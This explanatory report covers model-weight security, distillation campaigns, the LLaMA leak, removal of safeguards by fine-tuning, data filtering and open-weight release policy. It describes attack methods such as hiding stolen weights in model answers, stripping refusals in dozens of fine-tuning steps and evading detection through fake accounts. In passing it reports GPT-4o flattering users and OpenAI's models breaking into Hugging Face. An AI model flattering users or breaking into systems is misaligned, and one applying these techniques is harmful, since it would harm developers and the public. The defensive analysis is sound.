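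Gidney now thinks that his team should have published. He argues that announcing a secret solution draws attention to the problem, makes the solution easier to find because people know it exists, and lets criminals and governments know whom to threaten for the details. Gidney says that the contest was a direct result of Google's paper, which supports his point about attention. But the case is a weak test of whether such secrecy can work, because the team had already published the main ingredients, and a really new idea might have stayed secret for longer.

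Babbush and colleagues justified withholding the circuits by analogy with coordinated disclosure, which allows longer delays for flaws that are hard to fix. Fixing this one means replacing cryptography across the internet and in every affected cryptocurrency, and two months of secrecy covered very little of the time needed. Google aims to finish its own migration in 2029, and a draft from the US standards institute would allow some vulnerable methods until 2035.

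## Can weights be protected from theft and from imitation through queries?

Another researcher worked out Google's quantum circuits without stealing them, partly from papers the Google team had already published. A company that rents out an AI model and keeps the weights could lose its advantage to theft, if an intruder copied the file, or to imitation, if a competitor collected the model's answers and trained another model on them.

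Imitating a model through queries produces only an approximation, which the imitator has to pay to train, whereas stealing the weights gives the thief the model itself. But an imitator needs only customer accounts and doesn't have to break in. American developers say that imitation has at times involved millions of requests a day.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, identifies 38 ways someone might obtain a model's weights. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, sorts these into nine categories, including running unauthorised code on the developer's machines and using an employee's login. The methods range from tricking an employee to a military takeover, according to a RAND newsletter.

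A thief needs only one of the 38 attack methods to work, but most thieves couldn't carry out most of them. Nevo and colleagues therefore estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each one. They described five classes of attacker and defined a security level (SL) for each, with a preliminary example of a system that might meet it.

| Level | Whom it should probably stop | Rough size of the operation |
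|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for an opportunity | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and malicious insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The same states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

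The budgets make SL3 look weak for a leading model. RAND calls the weights a developer's "crown jewels" because they contain the results of its spending on data, computing and research. If a model costs $300 million to develop, a state could steal it for $10 million, about 3% of the development cost.

Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could reach SL5 in 2024, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Almost every commercial model interacts with the internet, but according to SecurityWeek, they also thought that current methods probably can't secure complex future models that have to do so.

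### Where do developers stand?

Anthropic was unusually specific about its protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at capable non-state attackers, and did not claim to stop sophisticated insiders. That is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly in its safety framework and recommends higher ones as models become more dangerous, starting at SL2 for some cyber and weapons-related abilities. These levels are targets, and outsiders can't tell from the framework whether the company has reached them.

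There is little outside confirmation of developers' security measures. In a later study, RAND researchers extended the scale to algorithmic insights, the unpublished research knowledge behind a model, and listed 44 ways to steal them. They wrote that the measures at the lower levels match practices that most leading developers "might already be implementing". They had good reason to be cautious, since a developer that published the details of its defences would also help attackers.

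Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of weights, but that is weak evidence of good security. Nobody misses a copied file, and an intelligence service that had a rival country's best model would hardly announce it. (Meta's LLaMA weights did leak in 2023, but Meta had already handed them to approved researchers.)

### Fewer people, protected processors

The simplest defence is to keep few copies of the weights and give few people access to them. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 employees can each copy the weights alone, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing them in a given year. The chance of a theft is then about 1% a year. If copying requires two people, a theft takes two dishonest employees, and the chance that the 100 include at least two is about 0.005%. This calculation assumes that employees turn dishonest independently, which may be wrong, since a foreign intelligence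 service that has recruited one may well try to recruit a second.

Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit. But a processor normally has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them, and someone with enough control over the machine can then read them from memory. Confidential computing reduces this risk by having the processor decrypt the weights only inside a protected area, called an enclave, which even the machine's administrator can't read. A separate system releases the key only after the hardware has proved which program it is running. SecurityWeek reported that Nevo and colleagues wanted developers to adopt such enclaves as standard. But an enclave does little if the approved program has a flaw that lets data out.

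### How long would it take to copy a model?

Large models have some natural protection against theft because they take a while to move. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupies one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time a thief would need to transfer it is that size divided by the speed of the connection.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
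| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

A thief could finish overnight at the fastest of these speeds but would need three months at the slowest, which would give the security team more time to notice. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun limiting outgoing traffic for this reason. A thief can shorten the times by compressing the weights. Storing them at half a byte each, for example, halves every time in the table but loses some accuracy. The limit must also cover every other way to take the weights out, including carrying them on a disk.

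A strict limit on outgoing data is hard to keep because answers to paying customers count toward it too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one group of fraudulent accounts that drew nearly 3 million exchanges a day from Claude at its peak. If the average answer was 1,000 tokens long, at about four bytes each, that comes to 12 gigabytes a day, or 1.1 megabits per second. This group alone would have used up the strictest limit in the table. A service for millions of people needs a far higher limit, which could leave room for stolen data to go out unnoticed.

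A developer can partly protect the weights from theft by not connecting the machines that hold them directly to the internet. All answers then pass through a gateway that lets out only text, and the developer can limit each account separately. An intruder who controls a machine running the model might still hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking answers.

A developer can check whether an intruder is hiding stolen weights in a model's answers. A language model picks each token partly at random, so the developer can record the random numbers, rerun a sample of the answers on a separate machine and compare the results. An unaltered answer should come out almost the same, but it won't always match exactly because processors round numbers slightly differently from run to run. That leaves a little room for hidden data. Roy Rinberg and colleagues tested the method in 2025 on open models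 with up to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, it cut the information an intruder could hide to less than 0.5%, which they equated to slowing the theft by a factor of more than 200. A theft that would have taken a month would then take over 16 years. Leading models are much bigger than those in the test, and the check works only if the intruder doesn't also control the machine that performs it.

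### Distillation, step by step

None of these measures stops a customer from learning from the answers. In distillation, the stronger model is called the teacher and the one in training is called the student. The student's developer usually proceeds as follows:

1. It collects prompts in the areas it wants to improve, such as programming tasks.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, with the teacher's reasoning if it can get it.
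3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running each program to see whether it works.
4. It fine-tunes the student on what remains, so that each token of the teacher's answer becomes more probable given the prompt and the tokens before it.
5. It may continue with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well with a grader. The teacher can also supply the tasks and the grades.

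Step 4 minimises −Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁), where *x* is the prompt, *yₜ* is the teacher's *t*-th token and *p* is the probability that the student gives it. Reasoning is valuable because it fills in the steps between *x* and the final answer. A student trained only on the final answer to a hard problem learns much less about how to solve the next one.

Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about doing it to somebody else's model without permission.

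### The accusations of February 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told a US House of Representatives committee in a letter that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models. In the letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI said that Chinese companies used outside services to get around its access restrictions. Google made a similar complaint that month.

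Anthropic gave the most detail in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused three Chinese laboratories of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. All three targeted reasoning or agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and reword politically sensitive ones.

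Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could produce legitimately. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of variations on the same prompt. It attributed them to particular companies through IP addresses and request metadata, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

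Anthropic can count the requests to its own servers, but outsiders cannot verify who sent them because it has not published the underlying records. The three Chinese companies it accused had not replied when Fox News published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*.

### The accusations since then

In June Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company behind the Qwen models, of distilling its models. According to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, the accusation covered 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In September Anthropic raised its count for Alibaba to over 151 million exchanges and named six other companies. It gave no number of exchanges for two of them, MiniMax and SenseTime. The daily averages in the table are the number of exchanges divided by the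 number of days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The two Alibaba counts overlap, so they can't be added together. The growth since February may also partly reflect better detection.

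Some of the September claims go beyond distillation. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented the replies as their own models' work and saved the exchanges for training. One of these customers, probably connected to the Chinese military, had apparently asked Moonshot's model to analyse surveillance footage, and the request went to Anthropic, an American company.

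The same month, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA backed the accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun, and said the Chinese government probably knew.

### How the other side replies

Alibaba did not immediately answer requests for comment in June. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that it did not immediately answer them in September either. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China's government rejected the American claims and promised countermeasures if the United States used them to hold back Chinese AI.

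The fullest reply comes from Tian Feng, in an interview with the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Tian called distillation a standard industry technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. He used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

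Fortune (2026) describes a dispute about where fraud ends and normal practice begins. Opening accounts under false names or with stolen cards is hard to defend, whatever the purpose, but training on another model's answers is more ambiguous. Anthropic's terms forbid it, but critics say American developers have themselves trained on pirated books and other people's articles. Tom's Hardware cites a newspaper report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data.

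### What does an imitation learn?

DeepSeek published a test of this in 2025, using its own R1 model as the teacher. It trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. The student solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek trained the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning and no teacher. So reasoning can transfer well with far fewer examples than the millions in Anthropic's accusations. Anthropic reports the same from its own research for coding, tool use and logical reasoning.

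Factual knowledge seems to transfer worse. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained weaker models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the resulting models were about as good as ChatGPT, but tests showed that they had mostly picked up its style and had hardly improved at tasks that were rare in the training examples. The models were small by today's standards and had no reasoning traces to learn from. The finding may therefore apply less to a large company with a strong model of its own, but it's still a good reason to test what an imitation can do rather than judge it by its style.

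Safeguards also transfer badly. A student model learns to refuse only if its training examples include refusals, and someone collecting useful answers has no reason to keep refusals. The student's developer can train its own safeguards, but Anthropic expects that unauthorised imitators mostly won't match the safeguards of the original models.

Anthropic claims that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the collected exchanges contain little on these subjects, but it gave no figures. If this is true, filters that block dangerous questions offer only partial protection against imitation, because the distilled model can also learn general reasoning from harmless answers.

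### Imitation or independent progress?

The three US agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". They infer this from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the data, not how much it helped. Their document also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1. This can't be right as written, because the agencies themselves date R1 to early 2025, months before either of those models existed. They may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind.

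If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total about 150 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens before any fine-tuning, roughly 100 times as many. A company therefore still needs its own data, engineers and processors to build a model worth improving. But the R1 experiment shows that a comparatively tiny set of good examples can make a large difference at the end of training.

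MiniMax's campaign has the clearest link to a particular product. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. If the attribution is correct, this is good evidence that MiniMax wanted Claude's latest abilities for its own training. But only MiniMax could measure how much Claude's answers improved its model, by training it both with and without them.

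Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company couldn't quantify them precisely. Anthropic also has a stake in the answer, because it competes with these laboratories and argues that their progress depends in significant part on copying, and so doesn't prove that American export controls on chips have failed. Distillation probably sped up several Chinese models, but the public evidence doesn't show by how much.

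### Defences against imitation

Anthropic now shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the original, looks for coordinated accounts, and makes suspicious users prove their identity. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests its newer methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%.

Many exchanges could still get through after this reduction. If it applied evenly to Alibaba's peak of 3 million exchanges a day, between 30,000 and 300,000 a day would remain. An imitator could then collect 800,000 examples, as many as DeepSeek used, in between three days and four weeks. The comparison is rough because Anthropic measured reasoning tokens, not exchanges. The reduction figure is also Anthropic's own, and Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the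 company doesn't know how long the defences will withstand new techniques.

Safeguards against distillation also affect legitimate customers. Anthropic puts the rate of false alarms below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If honest customers sent 100 million requests in a day, the safeguards would block nearly 100,000 of them at a rate just under 0.1%. Since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, and the charge applies to honest users too. Some developers have had to rewrite their software to fit the new restrictions.

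The US agencies recommend the more drastic step of making answers subtly worse for suspected distillers. An honest customer mistaken for a distiller might unknowingly put a degraded answer into a product, whereas a customer who is refused knows it and can complain.

Closing accounts doesn't prevent imitation using transcripts that already exist. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had collected them through intermediary services. SenseTime didn't need an account to get these records, and the people in the conversations may have been ordinary customers.

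### Are restricted models harder to imitate?

Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. That isn't surprising, since an approved hospital or power company would stand out if it suddenly sent a million programming puzzles.

Zhipu reportedly tried to collect cyber skills from Fable, the public version of Mythos, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Fable's safeguards seem to have worked, but Zhipu got what it wanted from another American company's leading model, using the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that an American evaluation centre rated the resulting model, GLM-5.3, the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

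Imitators may also be able to copy some of the restricted model's abilities through the public version. The three US agencies say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable's filters block most hacking requests but allow ordinary programming and reasoning, which come from the same underlying abilities that Mythos uses. If Anthropic is right that general reasoning carries over to dangerous subjects, an imitator can learn some of what makes Mythos dangerous without querying Mythos.

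## What control remains when weights are shared or published?

Many developers choose to share their model's weights, some with approved researchers and others with anyone who wants to download them. After that, a developer has to rely on contracts, on marks that might identify a leaker, and on any safeguards it built into the weights.

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered a language model called LLaMA to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. Applicants filled in a form, and Meta said it would decide case by case. Those it approved agreed to a noncommercial licence and received the weights, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters.

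A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, someone posted a link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link used BitTorrent, which lets people download a file in pieces from one another, so there was no central server to shut down. Analytics India Magazine reports that someone also proposed adding the link to LLaMA's official page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, supposedly to save bandwidth.

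Meta did not deny the leak and stood by its approach, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. It asked websites to remove copies for copyright infringement, and at least one copy on GitHub went offline. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned users against uploading the weights. Such requests work on companies that can be contacted and held legally responsible, but they did not affect people who already had the file. CyberScoop found the model easy to download from several torrents.

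Analytics India Magazine also claimed that the leaker had left in the files a unique identifier meant to catch leakers. The claim is unconfirmed, but if it is true, Meta could have identified the leaker and still had no way to get the model back. In July 2023, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

### How long will a shared file stay private?

Suppose a developer gives its weights to *n* organisations, each with the same chance *p* of leaking them in a year. If leaks are independent, the chance that no organisation leaks the weights that year is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table assumes that *p* is 1%.

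| Organisations with a copy | Chance of no leak in one year | Chance of no leak in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 61% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% |
| 200 | 13% | 0.004% |

The 1% is invented, and LLaMA's leak within about a week suggests that the real figure can be much higher. The calculation also assumes that leaks are independent, but they may come in clusters, for example because organisations that use the same software may all be open to the same intruder. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all 200 organisations have no risk and a 50% chance that each has a 2% risk. The average risk is still 1%, but the chance of a year without a leak rises from 13% to 51%.

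The formula also applies to 200 customers with accounts on a hosted service, any of whom might lend out a login. But the developer can end that risk by closing all 200 accounts when a project ends, whereas copies of the weights stay on backup disks and old laptops for years. A developer that discovers a shared login can also close that account and keep serving the other 199 customers. If one of 200 organisations makes its copy of the weights public, it no longer matters how careful the others are.

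### Licences, fingerprints and missing pieces

A licence lets the developer sue users who break its terms, which matters to a company with assets and a reputation but much less to an anonymous user or a foreign army. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open models were used in Chinese military work that the licence prohibited. Tse and colleagues add that restrictions on the original model often disappear when someone uploads an altered version. A gated download, which requires users to identify themselves, has a similar weakness because it controls only the first copy.

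A developer can also fingerprint the weights, with a different fingerprint in each recipient's copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods. One trains the model to respond unusually to particular inputs, and the other adds a faint pattern of noise across the weights. Statistical tests can also show whether two models come from the same original, which helps expose a renamed copy. Tse and colleagues accept that a determined user can defeat these methods. Fingerprints should still make approved recipients more careful, which lowers *p* in the formula. They won't deter a thief who steals a recipient's copy, because the fingerprint identifies that recipient.

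Another option is to hand over only part of the model. In a split deployment, most of the layers run on the user's machine and the rest stay on the developer's server, so the developer can still cut the user off. But the two machines must exchange data for every token, which makes the model slow. An attacker may also be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and Casper and colleagues say nobody knows how many layers a developer would have to withhold to prevent this. Encrypting the model so that it can run without anyone reading the weights is further from practical use. Current methods work on models with tens of millions of parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B has thousands of times as many.

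### Why users can train refusals away

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in a long first stage of training on trillions of tokens. Its developer then trains it, much more briefly, to refuse harmful requests. This second stage mainly changes when the model uses that knowledge. The knowledge stays in the weights, so a small amount of further training can undo the refusals.

Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning undoes the usual safeguards within dozens of steps, where each step is one adjustment of the weights. Developers of tougher methods often claim resistance to thousands of steps, but when other researchers attacked those methods, the best withstood several hundred. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents may accidentally remove some safeguards.

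Most users don't have the skills to remove a model's safeguards, but they can download a version that somebody else has altered. Thousands of text models with their safeguards removed are already online.

Tamper-resistant training tries to make the alteration harder. In one version, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful material, as an attacker would, measures how much of the unwanted ability comes back, and adjusts the original so that less comes back next time. Özcan and colleagues call one such method, TAR, promising, but earlier tests found that it struggled against fine-tuning and made the model write worse. Casper and colleagues point out that such methods train against a narrow range of attacks, while a real attacker can use any attack.

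Comparing these methods is difficult because researchers have used different attacks and measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common test and applies nine attacks to 21 open-weight models. A count of steps can also be falsely reassuring, since thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### Deep Ignorance

Evo 2's developers left dangerous material out of its training data, and researchers have tried the same with language models. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. One model saw all the data. For the others, the team first removed documents on dual-use biology:

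1. A simple program searched every document for terms from a blocklist. More than 90% of the documents passed and stayed in.
2. In the strict version, the team removed all the others, which came to 8.4% of the main training set.
3. In a milder version, a small classifier gave the flagged documents from the last phase of training a second look. It cleared nearly half of them.

The full filtering process used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

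The team tested the models with multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology that is harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. It also used a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

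The team then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid those other methods.

This is a large improvement, but the attack was small. It used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training and took 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed $3 per processor per hour. The experiment shows that filtering can stop a hobbyist, but not whether it would stop a well-funded laboratory. Fine-tuning restored some of the viral knowledge missing from Evo 2, so results may also differ between kinds of model.

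Filtering a model's training data doesn't stop it from using dangerous information that somebody gives it later. When O'Brien and colleagues included a paper's abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, largely prevented this. But no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

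O'Brien and colleagues reply that people who can find the right document could also read it themselves, so the model adds little. That is true of their test, because they chose questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the abstract. It may be less true of a long technical paper that a novice can't follow without help. The same weakness could be useful in a hosted model, because a developer could filter the training data and then let the model consult a library of dual-use papers only for verified scientists.

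A developer can filter out much of virology and still have a good general model, but hacking is harder to separate out because a model that writes and repairs software has to know how software breaks. Tse and colleagues mention attempts to confine a chosen ability to a separate part of the model that the developer would leave out of the published file. Researchers have shown this only on a small scale. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says the company is also studying whether dangerous abilities can be separated from general intelligence.

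### Testing the worst case

If users can remove the safeguards, a developer should test what the model can do without them. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it published gpt-oss, an open-weight language model. It fine-tuned one version to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and another at hacking. OpenAI reported that both did worse than o3, a hosted model it had rated below its high-risk threshold. In biology, gpt-oss was at most slightly ahead of existing open models. OpenAI took these results as support for releasing the model.

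Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. They also note that OpenAI's researchers found one form of data filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, so the success of Deep Ignorance may depend on details of the method.

A worst-case test covers only the training methods that the testers know and can afford. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged its cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, says the new model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from further training.

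The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public for two months by then. Another organisation with enough skill, data and computing power could have started from the same weights and attempted the same thing. Even Z.ai says its model's cyber abilities grew faster than it expected, although Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities. An outside tester in June would probably have underestimated what could be developed from the weights.

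### The case for publishing

The most direct argument for publishing weights is that people outside the company can examine them. Someone who can only send requests to a model sees its answers, but studying how it reaches them often requires the weights. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims on a version that won't change between tests, unlike the hosted models whose refusal rates shifted within weeks in the BioTIER study. Much of the evidence on safeguards comes from open models. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could study how removing part of the training data changes a model.

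Outside scrutiny helps less with repairing a model than with finding its flaws. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't have done that with its open-weight model gpt-oss, whose larger version has had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected file, but each user has to decide whether to install it.

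The second argument for open weights is that if only a few companies hold capable models, those companies decide who can use them, at what price and for what. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) credits open models with reducing the market control of a few large developers and bringing in people with fewer resources. Users can also keep their data to themselves, which matters to hospitals and banks. But open weights spread the use of AI more widely than the ability to build it, because a company still has to pay to train the model and can stop publishing at any time.

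Published weights also reach people whom companies wouldn't vet, or wouldn't vet in time. An independent researcher who can't apply for an offensive tier can download a model immediately, and so can someone in a country where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude. Even well-known organisations can struggle to get access when they need it. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face wanted AI help with its investigation. Axios reports that the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2. A trusted-access programme might have admitted Hugging Face eventually, but a company investigating a break-in can't wait long for approval.

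This is a strong argument for having some capable model available without a gatekeeper, but a weaker one for publishing every new model, since GLM-5.2 was good enough for the task without being the most capable model in the world.

### What does one more open model add?

NTIA's report judges open models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm that publishing a model adds to what people could do anyway. A risk counts only if it meets three conditions:

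- It is greater when the weights are public than when the developer keeps them.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines and smaller AI models.
- It goes beyond the risk from models whose weights are already public.

Benefits have to pass the same test. A model that explains how to write a phishing email adds little under the second condition, because criminals already manage without it. A model that finds unknown flaws as well as Claude Mythos does might meet all three conditions. The existence of Mythos would not rule this out, because vetting keeps most people from using it, and those people would gain access to the new model.

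In July 2024 NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that the government should restrict open weights or that it never should. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. That was reasonable at the time, but NTIA relied partly on its view that no current model helped with biological or chemical weapons more than the internet did. Ten months later Anthropic said it could no longer rule out such help from Claude Opus 4. NTIA had warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after developers had released the models.

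The third condition has another weakness, because every release raises the baseline for the next. As a hypothetical example, suppose a regulator objects only when a model adds more than 10% to the existing risk, and each new model adds 5%. After ten releases the risk is 63% higher, although no model exceeded the limit. Tse and colleagues recommend reviewing the cumulative trend as well as each release, which would reveal the increase. But by then the regulator can only refuse the eleventh model, since the first ten are still available.

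### Tiers for open weights

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe, instead of choosing between open and closed. Most models would stay open. If a model crosses a risk threshold but has clear scientific value, researchers could apply to download it, much as they apply for health data from the UK Biobank. Others could use it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

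The sandbox is the stronger part of the proposal. Meta tried the other part, downloads for approved researchers, with LLaMA, and the risk of a leak grows with each new recipient. Tighter security rules would help, but a scheme that admits researchers around the world will soon have hundreds of copies to protect. Downloads seem better suited to models whose leak would be unfortunate but not disastrous.

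Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 briefly resembled a tiered scheme. The company gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and planned to withhold the weights for two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require. A researcher quoted in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights. Z.ai then published the weights and acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with them.

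Z.ai also helped to write Tse and colleagues' framework, which presents this release as an example of good practice. The framework sorts models into green (full release), yellow (restricted or staged release) and red (no release) zones. It sensibly tells developers to judge an open model by what a skilled team could get it to do, and so to set the danger threshold lower than for a hosted model. But developers classify their own models, and a developer that disagrees with the others can still publish.

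Under the framework, the threshold also depends on how well a society can withstand misuse. A country that patches its software quickly and screens DNA orders could tolerate a more capable model. But a developer can't publish weights only for well-prepared countries, so it would also have to consider the least prepared ones.

### Controls outside the file

Once the weights are public, the remaining controls have to act on something else that a harmful user needs. Download sites are the easiest place to start. Hugging Face can remove a model altered for abuse, which keeps it away from casual users. But it hosts so many models that it struggles to find these, and people can still share a removed model by torrent.

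Some control remains through computing power, because the largest models need expensive processors. NTIA expects big, heavily used models to run mostly in commercial data centres, where legal orders have more effect. Cloud companies could check the identity of customers who rent many processors, or refuse to run known dangerous versions. But to enforce that refusal, they would have to inspect what their customers run, and many people choose open models for privacy. This control weakens as smaller models become more capable, and it wouldn't affect a group that owns its processors.

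For biological and chemical weapons, the strongest remaining control is over physical materials. NTIA points out that information may not be the main obstacle, because producing an agent also takes equipment and expertise. A DNA supplier can refuse a dangerous order whether the buyer got help from a hosted model, an open model or a textbook. Gaps in order screening therefore matter more as open models become more capable.

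A cyberattack needs no such materials, just a computer, a connection and a flaw to exploit. Defenders can remove only the flaw, and open models can help them find it before attackers do. Z.ai says its models have found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, and it offers to scan other projects for their maintainers. But as with EternalBlue, a patch protects only those who install it.

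## How much time does a restriction buy?

A head start is the time between a restricted release and when an equivalent capability becomes available without restrictions. Most restrictions on AI models will probably end this way, because other developers keep improving their models and some publish the weights. But a restriction that will eventually fail can still be worth having if defenders use the time for work that lasts, such as patching. Even after the EternalBlue exploit leaked, it didn't work on computers that had Microsoft's patch.

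Whether a head start is long enough depends on how long the work takes. Six months is plenty for a two-week repair but far too short to replace the cryptography in every bank.

### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 to gain time, because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations.

| Date in 2019 | Release |
|---|---|
| 14 February | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and publishes a version with 124 million parameters |
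| May | OpenAI publishes the version with 355 million |
| 20 August | OpenAI publishes the version with 774 million |
| 22 August | Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University publish their own copy of the full model, with 1.5 billion |
| 5 November | OpenAI publishes the full model |

Gokaslan and Cohen replicated the full model from OpenAI's published description, a similar collection of web pages and another group's code. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. Their version ended the full model's head start after 189 days. OpenAI held its own version back for another 75 days, although larger models were available by then, to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

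OpenAI's head start with GPT-2 could easily have been shorter. It lasted six months partly because others were willing to wait. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, and some developers of similar models had chosen staged releases of their own.

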